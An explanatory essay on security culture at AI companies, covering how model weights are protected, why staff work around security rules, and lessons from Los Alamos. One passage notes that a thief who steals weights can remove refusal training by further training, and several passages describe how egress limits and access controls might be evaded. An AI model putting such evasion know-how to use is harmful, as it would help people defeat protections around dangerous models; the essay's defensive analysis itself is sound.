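# Security culture in AI labs: why staff work around the protection of model weights, and what wins their acceptance

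## Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A company trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the weights until the network performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, which for the largest models takes up a terabyte or more, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. AI companies therefore protect it with access limits, approvals, monitoring and secrecy rules. These measures take up the time of the companies' own researchers, who use the weights daily.

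Jason Clinton, chief information security officer at Anthropic, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which contains the model's weights. He added that researchers wanted to get their work out, and that his team had to "make them feel like we're helping them be successful". Some staff who do not feel helped will work around security rules to get their work done, usually without hostile intent. AI companies therefore need to know when staff who are paid to move fast will accept a measure that is sound in principle.

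### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), made the case for guarding the weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. All the expensive inputs to a model end up in its weights. Estimates at the time put the training cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A thief also needs the network's layout, or architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

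Theft also removes a model's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the study's first author, explained how in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company that offers a model over the internet can watch what customers ask and cut off those who abuse it. A thief runs the copy on other machines, where the company can't monitor its use. If the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a thief can undo that with some further training. No one can recall the file once it has spread, as Meta learned when the weights of its first Llama model leaked in March 2023.

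William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because outsiders already knew how to train models and were catching up quickly. RAND accepts part of this, agreeing that once a company has published a model, guarding its own copies is pointless. The case for protection rests on unpublished models with dangerous abilities, and for those Nevo's answer to Falcon seems right. If someone can do something terrible with a stolen model, it hardly helps that a better one comes out a few months later. Still, an employee who shares Falcon's view will see security delays as a waste of time.

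A company cannot simply lock the weights away, because they are in constant use. Servers need them to answer customers. Engineers need them for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and other researchers use them to study the network's inner workings or look for faults. Most of this work does not require anyone to read the whole file, according to RAND, but many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a network's internals, are designed for full access. Where the rules allow it, researchers may also copy the weights to a separate server and work on them there. Much of the friction over security arises because the tools are designed for more access than the work requires.

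### Insiders, and outsiders who look like them

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems or offices. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. They may fall for a fraudulent email, set up a storage system wrongly, or talk too much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier RAND work from weights to the techniques behind them. Experts consulted for the paper saw a major risk in employees who reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks.

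A coerced insider acts under threat, sometimes a threat against family members. Nevo described a slower method to Rodriguez and Harris. The attacker first asks for small favours that break a rule no one seems to care about, and later threatens to report the insider for them. Minor rules therefore have a purpose that people who find them petty don't see.

Hostile insiders want to do harm or are willing to do it for money. Some are hostile before they are hired. A state can train a strong candidate and send them to apply for a job, though Nevo could not say how often this happens. Others have a grievance or a cause. Ana Montes, a clerical worker at the US Department of Justice, spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she passed it secrets from inside the US intelligence community from 1985 to 2001.

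Many cases fit none of these types neatly, because recruiters lie about who they are. An attacker can pose as a journalist to an employee who wants more openness, or as an ally to one who thinks AI progress should slow down. The employee then helps a hostile state while believing they are doing good. A company that trusts staff because they share its values is therefore less protected than it thinks.

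Outsiders can also get in by using an employee's account. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a maker of password software. It began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in a media program that its makers had fixed more than two years earlier. An attacker with a stolen login looks like the employee to the company's systems. Measures against insiders therefore also work against these attackers, and a security team can truthfully tell staff that limiting an account does not accuse its owner of anything.

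Nevo used a calculation to illustrate the limits of trusting individuals. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each will not leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so the risk of a leak is nearly two in three. With 20 people, it is still about one in three. The 98 percent is an assumed level of confidence, not a measured rate of theft, and the calculation assumes that each person's behavior is independent of the others'. But it shows why careful hiring alone is not enough, and why security teams try to stop even people with access from taking the weights.

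### What the protective measures do to a working day

Each of the usual measures has a compliance cost: the time, effort and lost collaboration that it imposes on the person who follows it.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that the current task needs. It leaves fewer people worth bribing and fewer accounts worth stealing. One of RAND's stricter benchmarks would let at most 20 people copy the weights and give no one permanent access, so permissions would lapse unless renewed. A researcher would have to request access before starting, explain why, and ask again when the permission runs out in the middle of a project. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the group shrinks to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

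Under multi-party authorization, a sensitive action needs approval from at least one other person. This stops a thief acting alone, and it also protects against someone acting under threat or through a stolen login, because the attacker has to corrupt or fool two people. RAND recommends the rule for changes to sensitive code, and it recommends several approvals, including one from a senior executive, before anyone duplicates the full weights. The rule slows work because a colleague has to be available and willing to read the request properly. RAND also concedes that the separate security review it wants for sensitive actions may cause a significant delay.

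A restricted interface is software that lets staff use a model's weights without being able to copy them. For ordinary use, it can accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes functions that pass data into the model and training signals back through it without exposing the weights. These functions are hard to design safely, because one that reveals a little at each call may reveal everything over many calls. Software that expects the complete weights file stops working, and researchers have to do without it unless someone rebuilds it.

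Where researchers need to run their own code on the weights, the company can set an egress limit, which caps or blocks the data that can leave a protected network. This works because weights are so large. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, at which rate a single thief would need more than 80 years to move a one-terabyte file. But a compressed or partial copy might serve a thief almost as well, so RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. In RAND's example of 50 researchers with quotas, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out a hundred gigabytes in two months. Honest users reach the cap when an experiment produces large results, and RAND expects companies to need extra tools so that people do not use up a month's quota by accident. Its experts disagreed here too. Some thought that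 caps would barely affect legitimate work, and others that they would cripple it without stopping anyone.

Compartmentalization limits each person to the information they need for their work, so a spy in one compartment gets only a fragment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data. They describe how her request would be handled at increasing levels of RAND's protection scale, which runs from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states.

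With no compartments, a colleague answers Chen's request by pasting the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under an informal need-to-know rule, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead, who shares a summary. Once the company has formal compartments, a researcher with clearance for the recipe must write a version without the sensitive details, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two groups. At the next level, two people have to approve the transfer. At the highest level, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and she receives it on a storage device at a designated handover point. The example shows how the steps accumulate, but it gives no durations, so the delay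 in days is unknown. It also concerns know-how, which is harder to contain than a file.

Unlike the other measures, monitoring mostly lets people carry on with their work. The company logs each use of the weights, software searches the logs for unusual patterns, and people check a sample by hand. This helps catch anyone who gets past the other barriers. It may also deter others, which is one reason to tell staff about it, as RAND recommends. Logging takes little of researchers' time, but they bear the burden of being watched and having to explain themselves, since a new experiment can look as unusual as a theft. Chen's request, for example, was proper but still set off an alert.

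In a May 2024 press release, RAND (2024) listed the measures that companies should adopt first, including giving fewer people access to the weights, hardening interfaces and running programmes against insider threats. None was widely used then, but RAND judged all of them feasible within a year.

### Security culture and safety culture

Security culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that decide whether staff protect sensitive assets when no one checks. RAND prefers to enforce rules with software wherever feasible, for instance by disabling the ports into which people plug unapproved devices, rather than depend on culture. That works for files, but no software stops a researcher from describing a technique at a party, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone cannot deal with such leaks. Software also cannot make people report their suspicions about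 a colleague. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that when an attacker has compromised an employee, somebody nearby usually suspects it, and a great deal depends on whether that person reports it. He said there was much evidence for this but named no study, so the claim rests on his judgement as an expert.

Safety culture, in the wider sense, is concern about the harm that the models themselves do. Where it is strong, staff look hard for dangerous behaviour, and managers will hold back a product if staff find it. Safety culture and security culture share an interest in preventing theft, because a thief who removes a model's safeguards undoes the safety work that went into them. Clinton told VentureBeat that Anthropic worried much less about losing intellectual property than about powerful technology reaching irresponsible hands. A researcher who shares that worry has a reason to put up with security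 delays, probably a better one than loyalty to an employer's trade secrets.

They diverge on secrecy, because people can only object to what they know about. At the top of the scale, Chen could not question a recipe that she may not see, or warn a team whose members she cannot name. The stricter levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe also require confidentiality agreements for each compartment and company review of what staff publish, either of which can block a warning as easily as a leak. The recruiters' stories add to the problem. If spies court employees who want more openness or slower progress, a security team has grounds to watch the people who worry most about safety, and those people may notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do list whistleblower reporting and protection among the basic measures against insider threats, presumably because an employee with a safe way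 to raise a concern has less reason to take it to a stranger who claims to be a journalist.

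## Why employees work around security rules

Long before AI companies had weights to protect, staff in other workplaces wrote down their passwords, lent each other accounts and copied files onto unapproved devices. When researchers went into offices and hospitals to ask why, many people said they cared about security but could not follow the rules and still get their work done. Security departments had mostly blamed ignorance or carelessness.

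### Passwords in two companies

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied how people use passwords at work. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then held 30 long interviews at that company and a construction firm.

Half of the people who returned the questionnaire said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be much higher. One employee said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month. Another said constant changes led people to pick passwords that anyone could guess. The company required the changes to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they also made passwords easier to steal.

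Other rules clashed with the way people worked. Staff at the technology company worked in groups but had individual passwords, and wanted shared ones. The construction firm had group passwords even for personal material such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected them.

Adams and Sasse found that people who had to get around one badly fitting password procedure lost respect for the company's security as a whole. The security department took the evasion as proof that users could not be trusted and brought in stricter rules, which took more effort to follow and led to more evasion.

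Security departments also told staff very little, because they believed a defence is safer when fewer people know about it. Staff were left to guess how serious the threats were and which data was sensitive. One manager did not think hacking was a problem because he had never seen any. Employees often rated customer databases and financial data as less sensitive than personnel files.

### The compliance budget

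For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits of complying. The paper proposed that each employee has a compliance budget, a limited willingness to put up with security.

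Each rule uses up a little of this willingness. Most people will follow a single rule if it takes little effort and seems sensible. But employees feel the total burden, even if every rule looks reasonable to the person who wrote it. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance falls. Past that point, staff start to choose which rules to follow, and they can only take on a new one by dropping another.

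Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher will tolerate 20 minutes of security tasks a day, but the rules require six tasks of four minutes each, or 24 minutes. The researcher will probably skip the task that is easiest to avoid or most annoying that day, which could be the one the security team values most. Adding a minor rule can therefore lead staff to skip an important one.

The limit also varies. *Human factors* (2009), a column on the website Pelican Crossing, reports Sasse's point that security burdens weigh differently on different people and at different times. If the same researcher has a deadline and will tolerate only 12 minutes, they will skip three of the six tasks. A security team introducing a new approval step would do better to wait until the deadline has passed or to remove an old step first.

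Seventeen interviews cannot establish where the threshold is, or whether compliance falls gradually or all at once. The budget is more useful for setting priorities than for measurement. It gives a company a reason to identify the rules it would least like staff to drop, and to cut back on the others.

### Who pays for a rule, and who pays for a theft

The time adds up across a company. If 300 researchers each had the same hypothetical interruptions, six a day of four minutes each, each would lose 24 minutes, or 5 percent of an eight-hour day. Together they would lose 120 hours a day, the work of 15 full-time researchers. This lost time doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The real loss would be greater if people needed time to refocus after each interruption, and smaller if they could do other work while they waited.

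*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a physician whose dictation system timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, or about a tenth of his working time.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) applied this idea to the security advice experts give internet users. He argued that the experts treat users' time as free and that users are rational to ignore the advice.

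He weighs the time security advice takes against the time it saves. If an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes each user more than about one second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does. More generally, if advice lowers the chance of harm by Δp and the harm is H, following it makes sense only when the burden is below Δp × H.

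Herley then applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. Even at the minimum wage, that would pay for less than three minutes a year of checking web addresses. Banks usually refunded the money, so customers who checked addresses often gained nothing.

These are rough estimates about consumers, and Herley accepts that much of the advice does some good. For model weights, the same test can justify strict rules because the harm is much larger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the 15 lost posts costs the company $1 million a year and that a theft would do $1 billion of damage. The rules then cost $15 million a year, so they pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a theft by at least 1.5 percentage points. A good set of controls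 could plausibly do that, though a login prompt that everyone clicks through probably could not.

Individual researchers lose the 24 minutes today and perhaps miss a deadline. A theft of the weights would mostly harm the company and, if the model is dangerous, the public. Employees who own shares would also lose money, but only a small fraction of the total. A rule can therefore benefit the company and still leave everyone who has to follow it worse off.

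A security team can use up researchers' time without bearing the loss itself, and a researcher who skips a check puts other people at risk. The two groups also come to see the risk differently, because most researchers will go through hundreds of checks without ever seeing an attempted theft. Herley makes a similar point about browser warnings for faulty website security certificates. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. He argues that security experts plan for the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens when they ignore a warning, and they usually come to no harm.

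### Shadow security

Most people who work around a security rule do not give up on security altogether. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. Interviewers asked about the company's policies and did not press employees to admit breaking them.

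All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But many had experienced problems with the official way of doing so.

| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| A security measure blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They got past a block by a method outside the rules | 43 |
| Slow IT support made them find their own solution | 38 |
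| They wrote down passwords that they rarely used | 37 |
| They could not get information in time to do their job | 28 |

When these employees could not use the official method, they often devised their own, which they thought was safe enough. The paper calls this shadow security because the security department usually can't see it. One employee had no encrypted memory stick, so he moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Twelve people kept working copies on their laptops because the connection to the company network was poor. A new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used his colleagues' logins in the meantime.

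Each of these people had a reason, and some had taken precautions, but they were sometimes wrong about the danger. For example, deleting a file from a memory stick does not help if the stick has already gone missing. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that home-made protection can give staff a false sense of safety, since few of them know what an attacker might try.

Employees picked up much of their security behaviour from their teams. Fifty-seven people said they learned about security by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 62 said the company communicated too little about it. Managers decided who could see which data, but the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Teams developed different habits, some of them good. One employee learned to lock his screen because a teammate turned the display upside down whenever he forgot.

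Several people had tried to get the official rules fixed. Eight said that the company seemed to ignore their concerns, including one who had reported that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files. An employee who gets no answer has little reason to report the next problem, and the security team may then take the silence to mean that its rules work. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that companies check how each security measure affects people's work after they introduce it, and treat workarounds as information about where the rules don't fit that work.

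The counts may be skewed because the participants were volunteers. The company recruited them through its newsletter, with the encouragement of its head of security, and scheduled the first 120 who replied. Careless employees may have been less likely to volunteer, and annoyed ones more likely. Interviewers did not ask directly about violations, so the workaround counts are probably too low. Even so, they show that people who say they care about security often feel unable to follow the rules.

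### Workarounds in hospitals

Interviews depend on what people choose to tell, but Koppel and colleagues also followed clinicians at work. They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and 19 security and IT specialists. They found that workarounds were normal and mostly went unnoticed, and that experienced staff often taught them to newcomers as the correct way to do things.

Whole hospital units shared a password to a device and taped the password to the front of it. Staff wrote the code for a locked emergency supply room on its door so that a clinician who forgot the code could still get the supplies. At one hospital, the most junior member of a medical team was assigned to keep everyone's computer session from timing out.

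Access rights caused trouble because hospitals granted them for fixed roles, while people kept changing roles. Doctors in training move to a new service every 30 days, so someone has to reset their access each time. After a move, colleagues may consult these doctors about a former patient whose records the doctors can no longer open. A doctor who visits a hospital once a month may find that their password has expired, and can spend as long at the help desk as with patients.

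These shortcuts can hurt the patients they are meant to help. Koppel and colleagues cite cases in which doctors ordered medicine for the wrong patient because someone had left another patient's record open. The paper is good evidence that observation reveals practices that access logs and written rules do not show. It is weaker evidence of how common those practices are, because it gives no figures for each workaround and draws its examples from many different hospitals.

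### Ignorance, carelessness, cost or habit

Training can help employees who break rules because they do not know better. One employee told Adams and Sasse that his wife's maiden name would be a safe password, because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. The technology company responded by running software that tried to crack employees' passwords and then advised those whose passwords it had cracked. But most of the employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues quote on their workarounds seemed to know that their actions were insecure. Explaining the danger again would not have given them the encrypted memory stick or faster network they lacked.

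Discipline would be the right response if employees broke security rules out of carelessness, but most of the evidence suggests that they don't. Some employees invent their own precautions, which careless people would not bother to do. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their individual passwords. There are real exceptions, such as the person who told Adams and Sasse that he used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that they would take the blame if anything went wrong. Discipline also works badly when a large part of the workforce breaks the same rule, because a company can't punish everyone and people aren't deterred by threats it doesn't carry out.

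A stronger reason for workarounds is that security rules get in the way of work. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (2013), by Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, examined 126 employees' reasons for not complying and pointed to the conflict these employees saw between security and productive work. Kirlappos (2016), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, extended the research to a second organisation, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in all. He observes that managers may want both security and output but judge staff only on output.

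If this is right, companies should make compliance easier or reward it. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the secure option the default, so that insecure behaviour takes more effort. *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, by Liu, Wang and Camp, proposes a "risk budget" that gives insiders a reason to keep to the level of risk their organisation has chosen. Both proposals assume that people respond to effort and incentives. Researchers have since tested this assumption in field trials of easier tools and of training.

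The evidence for this explanation has two weaknesses. People asked why they broke a rule tend to blame the rule, and much of the support comes from one circle of researchers, since Sasse co-wrote the papers of 1999, 2008, 2013 and 2014. The hospital study reduces both problems because a different group carried it out and relied partly on watching people.

The effort of following a rule also doesn't explain, on its own, why workarounds last. A new doctor who learns a workaround on the first day is adopting a choice the team has already made, and the habit may survive even after the company fixes the rule that caused it. Refusing to lend a colleague a login can also look like distrust. Team leaders have to change habits like these, and they need training and the authority to get a bad rule changed.

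Employees probably first work around a rule because it is burdensome or unworkable, and their team then passes the workaround on. A company should therefore fix the rule before it lectures the team. Otherwise, it asks people to give up a method that works without offering them another.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these studies took place at an AI company. Their findings about time and access probably carry over best, because AI researchers face similar situations. The employees who kept files on their laptops had the same motive as a researcher who copies weights to a separate server because the approved one is slow. Doctors who lose access every 30 days face much the same problem as researchers whose permissions lapse mid-project, as they would under RAND's stricter benchmarks.

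Some security rules are more useful than others. Forced password changes and browser warnings did little good, so people lost little by ignoring them. Requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights, however, guards against theft, which is a serious danger. Researchers who understand that danger and agree that it matters may accept a delay that office workers would not.

AI researchers can also write their own tools, so their shortcuts can spread further than an office worker's, which usually help one person or one team. A researcher can turn a shortcut into software, share it with colleagues in an afternoon and have half the company depending on it before the security team finds out. The same skill could benefit the company, because researchers who help build a restricted interface can make sure it does what their experiments need, which outside designers might get wrong.

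Strong outside job offers weaken the threat of dismissal and give researchers the option to leave, which most of the people in these studies may not have had. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that technical barriers can stop workarounds while making staff resentful. Resentful researchers may leave, taking years of know-how with them, rather than complain and stay as an office worker might. A company with strict egress limits could then record excellent compliance and not notice the harm, because the staff who objected most would have left.

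Mistakes with model weights can also do more damage. A multinational can survive a few unencrypted memory sticks and learn from them, but one copy of the weights in the wrong place may be a total loss. An AI company that wants to learn from shadow security therefore has to find out where its rules don't fit researchers' work before workarounds put the weights at risk. That means asking researchers early and answering their complaints.

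Adams and Sasse thought a strict, authoritarian approach might work well in the military, but not in organisations that depend on teamwork and shared responsibility. AI companies depend on both, but they also worry about theft by foreign intelligence services, which military secrecy was designed to keep out.

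## Los Alamos: strict security in a research laboratory

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bombs, has had to combine research with military secrecy since 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project for the US Army, wanted strict compartmentalization, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, believed that physicists would solve problems faster if they could discuss one another's work. Groves tolerated fairly free discussion inside the guarded fence, including a regular colloquium. The staff included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union.

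Two more weapons laboratories followed, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and in 1977 all three came under the new Department of Energy. Contractors ran them for the government, with the University of California running Los Alamos.

### The 1999 findings on culture

*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a report for Congress, describes the scandal that led to stricter rules. Intelligence that emerged in 1998 suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but not with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count.

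In March 1999 Bill Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. A four-member panel under the former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. Its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), described a culture of "low regard for and, at times, hostility to security issues". The officials the panel interviewed did not agree on how to define the scientists' culture, but nearly all of them thought it was distinct and pervasive.

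The trait they mentioned most was arrogance. Few administrators understand nuclear physics, and the panel was not surprised that physicists resented rules written by people who could not follow their research. The panel also recognized that an official with only a vague idea of a project cannot easily tell which rules burden it unreasonably, or what a scientist might give away at an international meeting.

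Some of the resistance looked like compliance. When the department told one laboratory to monitor outgoing email for leaks, the laboratory monitored the messages but not the attachments. Managers could also wait for a reformer to leave, since the department had nine secretaries in 22 years. A deputy secretary drew up a list of security measures in 1996, and the department dropped them after he left.

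Scientists' attitudes cannot explain everything the panel found. Officials took 35 months to write a work order for a new lock at a building that held sensitive nuclear information, and 45 months to fix a doorknob that stuck open. Sandia answered to nine separate security organisations within the department, and the department's spending on security had fallen by about a third in a decade. The panel relied heavily on senior officials who spoke anonymously, so its account of the scientists comes largely from people who had trouble managing them. That makes it better evidence of bad management than of the scientists' views.

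The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that good science was compatible with good security. It cited the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, as a better model. There, a security official took part in every management decision, with a vote equal to a programme manager's. Each satellite programme paid for most of its own security, and its managers answered for any breach. Security staff could therefore build their requirements into a project while engineers were still planning it. The board acknowledged, however, that the office, which mostly supervises industrial contractors, does different work from a weapons laboratory.

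### Polygraph tests

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. The Department of Energy had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, but in March 1999 it began screening staff who were under no suspicion, starting with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. In August it proposed to test 3,000, and in the autumn Congress told it to cover 13,000. According to Cumming, the department cut its own plan back to 800 in December after some weapons laboratory employees protested. Congress widened the requirement again the next year.

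A group of senior scientists set out their objections in Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security* (1999). They imagined a laboratory with 5,000 employees, 50 of them spies, and a polygraph test that is right 90 percent of the time. The test catches 45 spies and misses five, but it also flags 495 of the 4,950 innocent employees. Of the 540 people flagged, about 92 percent are innocent. If there were only five spies, the figure would be over 99 percent.

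The department expected only 2 percent of tests to indicate deception, which would be 100 people in this example. The scientists replied that examiners could reach a rate that low only by making the test less sensitive, which would let more spies pass. They also noted that a polygraph works best on people who believe in it. Many laboratory employees had graduate degrees in the physical sciences and could read the research on the polygraph's accuracy.

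An independent review supported the scientists, who had an obvious interest in avoiding the tests. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that screening would either condemn too many loyal employees or miss too many serious threats, but acknowledged that the tests could deter violations and prompt people to admit them.

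In 2006 the department stopped polygraph screening without a specific cause, although it kept some random tests. Cumming reports that this reduced the number of employees covered from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. In 1999 Rudman's panel had treated the department's reluctance to accept polygraphs as foot-dragging. The people who resisted were largely right, at least on this point, but the rules took seven years to change.

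### The 2004 stand-down

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, ordered a stand-down, a suspension of all work except activities that he and the government judged critical. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that thousands of employees had to stop their normal work and join the search for the disks.

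The fullest account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and ranked them by risk. The 341 low-risk activities, such as office work, could restart once supervisors had met each employee individually to confirm their commitment to the rules. All 341 had permission to resume by mid-August. Riskier work needed a self-assessment and approval from a review board, the director and the government's site manager. The last activities resumed in May 2005, more than ten months after the halt. In the process, staff identified over 3,400 safety and security concerns, of which 430 had to be dealt with before work could restart.

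The disks had never existed, although someone had entered inventory numbers for them in the laboratory's records. According to GAO, the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Nanos said they had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory, and that the laboratory dismissed two people. The laboratory also said that an honestly completed sheet might have solved the mystery quickly.

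This was a cover-up, which is worse than the ordinary workarounds in offices and hospitals, but the system made errors likely. In late 2003 the laboratory had to keep track of more than 80,000 classified disks and similar items. It cut the number to about 35,000 by moving information onto secure networks, then destroyed another 15,000 during the stand-down. It put the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries run by security specialists, so scientists no longer had to look after the disks themselves. This change probably did more to prevent another false inventory than meetings about commitment could.

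### Why the cost estimates differ

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories within the Department of Energy, gave an upper limit of $370 million. The laboratory spent about $2 billion in the 2004 financial year, so the estimates equal roughly 6 and 18 percent of a year's spending.

| Cost | Laboratory's estimate | Government's upper limit |
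|---|---|---|
| Staff in research programmes | $74 million | $196 million |
| Administration and other support | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

The gap arose because no one had recorded how employees spent their time. The laboratory instead multiplied each unit's daily labour cost by the share of its work that was still suspended. GAO gives the example of a unit that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumes, the laboratory counts a loss of $6,000 a day, which falls to $1,000 a day when the moderate-risk work resumes too. Under the government's method, the loss stays at $10,000 a day until the last high-risk activity restarts.

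The laboratory and the government also treated support costs differently. The laboratory counted the cost of administrators only while their own work was suspended. The government also counted administrators who had gone back to work but were supporting research that had not resumed. If the laboratory had included them, its estimate would have been about $155 million.

The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Government officials accepted that their estimate was too high, because many people returned to their usual work long before their whole unit did. The laboratory's estimate was too low, partly because it left out work such as the months that 15 review board members spent on the restart. Scientists who could not run their experiments wrote papers or caught up on other projects, which had some value but was not always what they would have chosen. When the government asked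 for corrected time records, the laboratory replied that producing them would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. GAO recommended that contractors track the time from the start of any future stand-down.

Neither total includes all the later effects on research. The halt delayed one major X-ray facility by six months and added an estimated $14 million to the cost of a project to dismantle the plutonium cores of weapons. Managers said that almost all their programmes had recovered by the end of the 2005 financial year. The programmes caught up partly by cancelling less important tests and leaving less time to analyse the results of others, and some staff regularly worked overtime. A programme that cuts tests and analysis can meet its deadline and still do worse science, which delivery dates would not show.

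### Morale, departures and later compliance

Many people warned that strict security would drive scientists away. The Sandia group predicted low morale, staff losses and difficulty recruiting. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the polygraph, one speaker said that a false result casts doubt on a person's patriotism and often undermines morale. John Hamre, who headed a commission on science and security at the laboratories, judged that the vitality of their research was in danger in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. These people knew the laboratories well, but they offered predictions and opinions rather than counts of resignations.

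Departures after the stand-down would be hard to interpret because the government had already decided to open the contract for running Los Alamos to competition. The University of California had run the laboratory alone until June 2006, when, according to GAO, a consortium that included the university took over. Anyone who left in those years may have been worried about the new employer rather than angry about security.

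A 2001 report to the laboratory's management found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their research. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the procedures but had long thought the safety precautions cumbersome and unnecessary. The officials presented this as a problem of attitude. The office workers whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed made similar complaints about their own rules, and in their case the rules often needed fixing. But scientists can also be wrong about which precautions they need, as the student's injury shows.

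Violations continued after the stand-down began. GAO lists at least three serious safety incidents in which staff ignored procedures. One employee who inhaled acid fumes in June 2005 went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks. Fear of another shutdown would have been a reason to keep quiet, though nothing shows that this was the motive. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, the latest of several prominent security failures in almost a decade, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). These incidents show that ten months of disruption and individual meetings with staff were not enough to make everyone follow the rules, but they are too few to establish whether overall compliance rose or fell.

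### Where the comparison with AI companies holds

AI companies have much in common with the weapons laboratories. Their researchers also work in a field that few security officers understand, so some rules will be unreasonable and the people who write them may not notice. Both recruit from abroad, which widens the pool of talent but also gives foreign intelligence services more people to pressure. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted the laboratories to keep admitting foreign visitors, with better checks, because some had made almost irreplaceable contributions. Just as Los Alamos reduced its number of classified disks, an AI company can keep fewer copies of its weights so that it has fewer to guard.

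AI companies are in a different legal position from the weapons laboratories. Weapons scientists worked for contractors, but the government decided who received a security clearance, and Congress could require polygraph tests by law. A private company has to do its own vetting. Cumming notes that a 1988 law generally restricts employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants, with exceptions for government bodies and certain contractors. Most AI companies could not copy the polygraph programme even if they thought it worked.

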